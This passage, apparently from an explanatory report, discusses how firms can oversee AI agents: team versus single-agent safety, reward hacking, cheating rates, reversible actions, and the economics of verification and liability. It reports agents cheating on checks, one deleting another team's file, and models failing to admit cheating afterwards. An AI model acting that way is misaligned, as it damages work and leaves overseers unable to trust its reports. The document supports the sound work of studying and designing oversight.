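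*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for savings. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

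The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's software did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested. It was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the two weakest. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, and less likely to fix a problem if they found one, because each kept to its own part. When the researchers accounted for these behaviours statistically, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to four.

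Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other, having the manager review everything, and telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most consistent gains came from putting one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

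The effect varied by task. In a second task, building a news recommender, the most capable model had the smallest gap, at three points. All the models came from one company, and the sepsis task forced a trade-off that ordinary work may not involve. Still, the result gives firms reason to doubt that adding an automated reviewer to each step is enough to cover those steps. An hour of a person's time may be more useful spent testing the assembled product than approving its parts.

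Rejecting bad work may also not be enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, as did 34% of those that saw one an AI reviewer had rejected. Firms would therefore benefit from removing rejected work from the record that other agents read, as well as blocking its release.

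How much reviewers have to catch depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors") gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

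Over 1,000 runs like these, the best model would cheat eight times and the worst 628 times. A reviewer who caught half of the worst model's cheats would still miss 314, so the firm would gain much more by switching to the best model than by hiring her. These rates come from test scenarios and don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular business. They also measure how agents do tasks, not how they review them. A firm that picks a cheap model as its automated reviewer should test it in that role, because a reviewer can take shortcuts too.

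Escalation is especially weak if it depends on the agent reporting its own problems. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of its 475. Both are older than the best models on Gray Swan's list. When the testers asked afterwards, most of the models did not admit to doing anything wrong. A monitor that compares the agent's report with a log of its actions doesn't depend on the agent admitting a problem.

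### Actions that can be undone

Backups are one example of a wider approach, in which a firm lets the agent act without waiting when its actions are easy to reverse, and reserves human approval for irreversible ones.

Reports from users suggest that most of the damage agents do is reversible. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model rated 40.7% of them as causing no real damage, 38.1% as a recoverable loss, 17.1% as costly to recover from, and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. People choose which incidents to post, and nobody has verified them, so the true proportions may be quite different.

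The rare irreversible cases can nevertheless account for most of the damage. If a recoverable loss counts as one unit of damage, a costly recovery as ten and an irreversible harm as a hundred, the 3.4% of cases that are irreversible would cause about 62% of the total. That is a good argument for spending reviewers' time on those cases.

Undoing an action also requires somebody to notice the mistake in time. Imagine an agent that wrongly cancels insurance policies. Restoring a policy costs $50 if the customer notices within two weeks, but a customer who discovers the cancellation after a burglary loses $5,000. If 90% notice in time, the average wrong cancellation costs

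*0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $545*.

This cost is far less than $5,000, but almost all of it comes from the customers who didn't notice. Making restoration free would save only $45. A text message that raised the share who notice to 99% would bring the cost down to about $100. A waiting period before the cancellation takes effect would help in the same way, but it would also delay the cancellations that customers wanted.

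### Cheap execution and scarce verification

All of these designs ration human attention. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the shortage of attention will get worse as AI improves, and that checking will limit what the economy can get from AI. In their model, each task has a cost of automation, which falls as computing power and data accumulate, and a cost of verification, which depends on people's time and experience. A firm automates a task once the AI costs less than a worker's wage. It verifies the result only if verification costs less than it is worth to the firm. As automation gets cheaper, more tasks fall into what the economists call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where they are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

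At the company with the productivity target, each pull request involves about $19 of AI use and a $60 review, so review makes up 76% of the total cost. If the AI tool became ten times cheaper, the total would fall by only 22%. Review would then make up 97% of the cost, so almost all further savings would have to come from review.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which firms are automating first. Experts who correct AI systems also produce data that helps those systems replace them. This goes beyond Bainbridge's case of an operator losing a skill she once had, because a whole profession could stop producing people who ever learn it.

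Verification is also expensive when a mistake takes years to appear. An expert may read and approve a corporate strategy in an afternoon, but the firm also pays her to take responsibility for the outcome. Meanwhile, agents can produce good quarterly figures that hide the eventual failure.

#### What this implies for liability

In the economists' model, a firm puts less effort into verification as its share of the harm (*s* in the break-even rule) falls, and that effort disappears as *s* approaches zero. They propose raising *s* through strict liability (paying for harm even without negligence), compulsory insurance, or financial guarantees in proportion to the harm a firm's agents could do. To set premiums, insurers would need standard incident reports and records of what agents did. The economists expect sellers of AI agents to compete on their willingness to pay for failures, which would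 favour companies with a lot of capital.

Liability, unlike a law that requires a human reviewer, gives a firm no reason to pay reviewers to sign off without examining anything. The firm can use people, software or a technical barrier, and it saves money only if the check prevents harm.

Liability works only for harm that somebody discovers and proves. If 5% of the patients an insurer wrongly refuses win compensation equal to their loss, the insurer bears only 5% of the harm. To bear all of it, the insurer would have to pay those patients 20 times their loss. A firm also can't pay more than it owns. If it has $10 million and its agent causes $1 billion of damage, it bears at most 1%. Compulsory insurance would cover more, but only up to the insured amount. Catalini and colleagues accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest harms from near-AGI systems.

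#### Whether AI makes checking cheap too

AI can lower the cost of checking work as well as the cost of doing it. Anthropic's classifier, for example, stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Catalini and colleagues agree that some work is easy to verify. A mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how the AI found it.

They are more doubtful about having AI check AI, because the two can share blind spots, which also limit automated code review. But a firm can measure this overlap by giving the automated reviewer errors the agent has made and counting how many it catches. If the reviewer misses most of them, the firm can try a different model or send those cases to a person.

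Cheaper checking may not reduce the total amount firms need to spend on it. If the cost per case falls by 90% while the number of cases grows thirtyfold, total spending triples. Whether human attention then becomes scarcer depends on how much of the checking still needs a person, and the model's assumptions don't determine that share.

Some review will still need a person even if agents improve, because only the user can say what she wanted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people changed their minds about what counted as correct while the agent was working. Even a question about aquarium ticket prices had no single answer until someone specified which days the family would visit and whether they lived in Washington State. A better agent could find every price, but a person would still have to supply those details.
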